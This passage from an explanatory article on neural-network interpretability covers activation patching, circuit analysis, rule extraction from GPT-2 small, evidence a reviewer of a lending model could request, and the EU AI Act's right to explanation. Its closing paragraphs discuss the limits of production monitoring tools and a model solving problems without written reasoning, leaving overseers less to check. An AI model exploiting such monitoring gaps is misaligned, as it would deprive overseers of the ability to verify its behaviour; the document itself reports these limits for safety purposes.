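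| Positions patched | Result |
|---|---|
| All six, including the start token | The mark moves to position 2 and the answer becomes "even" |
| Position 3 only | The mark disappears and the score is 0 |
| Position 2 only | A second mark appears, cancels the first and makes the score 0 |
| The start token or position 1, 4 or 5 only | Nothing changes |

Patching one position at a time would have no effect at four of the six positions and would never change the answer to "even". A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a quantity, because the network may use copies of it elsewhere. In Dai and Fan's counting tests on language models, the effect also depended on where they changed the count.

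Testing every combination takes too much compute. For a model with 32 layers and an input of 1,000 tokens, even patching each layer output individually requires 32,000 tests. Analysts therefore need a hypothesis about where to look. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary note suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the network can guide the search, because they help predict whether changing the feature will affect behavior.

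Circuit analysis combines such tests to explain how the parts of a network produce an answer. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered much of an algorithm this way, but it covers only one behavior in one model. Circuit analysis may also leave out the decisive step. Friedman and colleagues note that earlier methods for tracing circuits of features took the attention pattern as given and explained only what happened after it.

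Taking the attention pattern as given makes no difference in a network with fixed uniform attention. But in relation-based counting, the start token's share of attention contains the count. An analysis that took this share as given could explain how the network turns it into a number, but not how the network counted. Friedman and colleagues mention newer work that also traces how features determine the attention pattern.

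### Rules extracted from a network

A written rule is easier to check than a map, because it predicts the answer for new inputs. The two-channel graph models described earlier learned simple counting rules during training. Friedman and colleagues tried to extract rules from an existing language model, GPT-2 small.

One method first trains sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then uses the weights of each attention head to find pairs of input features that activate a given output feature. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. About 100 such rules were enough to describe most of the studied features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers.

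A counting rule can arise when one word activates a feature and another suppresses it. Suppose a head attends equally to every copy of two words, A and B, where each A contributes 1 and each B contributes −1. If A occurs a times and B occurs b times among n tokens, the head outputs (a − b)/n. After ReLU, the feature is active exactly when A occurs more often than B. If the head attended twice as strongly to B, A would have to occur more than twice as often as B. An extra A never lowers the output, so such a rule cannot represent parity.

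Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules in GPT-2 small. Their main example is a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. The evidence is a set of example texts rather than a test that varies how often the word appears, and it does not show that the feature affects the model's output.

The evidence for suppression is better. Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of texts that activated a feature, and the feature's activity fell further with each copy. This suggests that the number of copies matters, although they ran the test to study rules about absence.

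The rules' accuracy scores are also somewhat inflated. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the rules could distinguish the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 texts that did not activate it at all. A counting rule matters most near its threshold, where activity is weak, but the test left out those cases.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Suppose a lender's model checks seven yes-or-no criteria and rejects an applicant who meets three of them. A map of the model's score gives each of the three criteria +1/7. If the map is exact, all three raised the score equally. But the map would be the same whether approval required four criteria or six, so a reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the applicant needed to meet one more criterion or three more.

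An attention map would support even less. It could show which positions a head averaged, but the attention may be identical for approved and rejected applicants, as the hand-built voting and parity networks show.

In this case the lender has a simple solution. Seven yes-or-no criteria have only 128 combinations, so the lender could run the model on all of them and publish the rule. Larger models need a combination of tests:

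| Reviewer's question | Evidence to request | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What does this map measure? | The method, the output it explains, the baseline and the baseline output | The rule, if other rules give the same map |
| What rule does the model follow? | Answers for every count and for shuffled inputs, or a written rule tested on new cases | Rare exceptions and untested lengths |
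| What would change this decision? | The smallest change found, and how thoroughly the developer searched | A smaller change, unless the developer has ruled one out |
| Which inputs act together? | Interaction scores and their accuracy on new masks | Large groups, and behavior on unmasked text |
| Does the model use a particular internal quantity? | Probe results with controls, and patches at several positions together | Other mechanisms that operate on other inputs |

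Which tests a reviewer can demand depends on access to the model. Anyone who can send inputs to a model can run count queries and shuffling tests, but probing and patching require its activations. A company that uses another company's model may not have those activations, so the developer would have to do the probing and patching itself or let an outside evaluator do it.

The European Union's AI Act places its duty to explain on the organization that uses the system. According to the July 2026 text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring.

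The organization must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not mention saliency maps or require anyone to disclose a model's algorithm. In the lending example, a sentence such as "you met three of seven criteria and needed four" would arguably satisfy this requirement better than any map. If an employee made the final decision, the organization would also have to explain how the model's output influenced it.

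Günther and colleagues consider current methods unsuitable for this right. They suggest that developers could also disclose how simple or stable a model is, or provide explanations that hold for a region of similar cases. For the rejected applicant, this could be a guarantee that no single change to the criteria would have led to approval.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a map without the threshold would be a poor explanation, because the applicant could not tell whether the lender had applied its rule correctly. The wording of Article 86 does not settle how much detail is enough.

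The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and national or EU law can create exceptions. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, the right will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar right in the EU's data protection law. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer guide from Austria's social ministry, gives 2 August 2026 as the right's start date, but it predates recent amendments to the Act.

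Developers of advanced language models remain cautious about tools that examine the models' internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

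Anthropic uses some internal monitoring tools in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An alert from such a tool can therefore be a reason to investigate, but the absence of alerts does not prove that a model is safe.

Models' written reasoning made maps more useful for parity and record counting, but relying on it is also becoming riskier. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of this work internally, reviewers will have fewer written steps to check.
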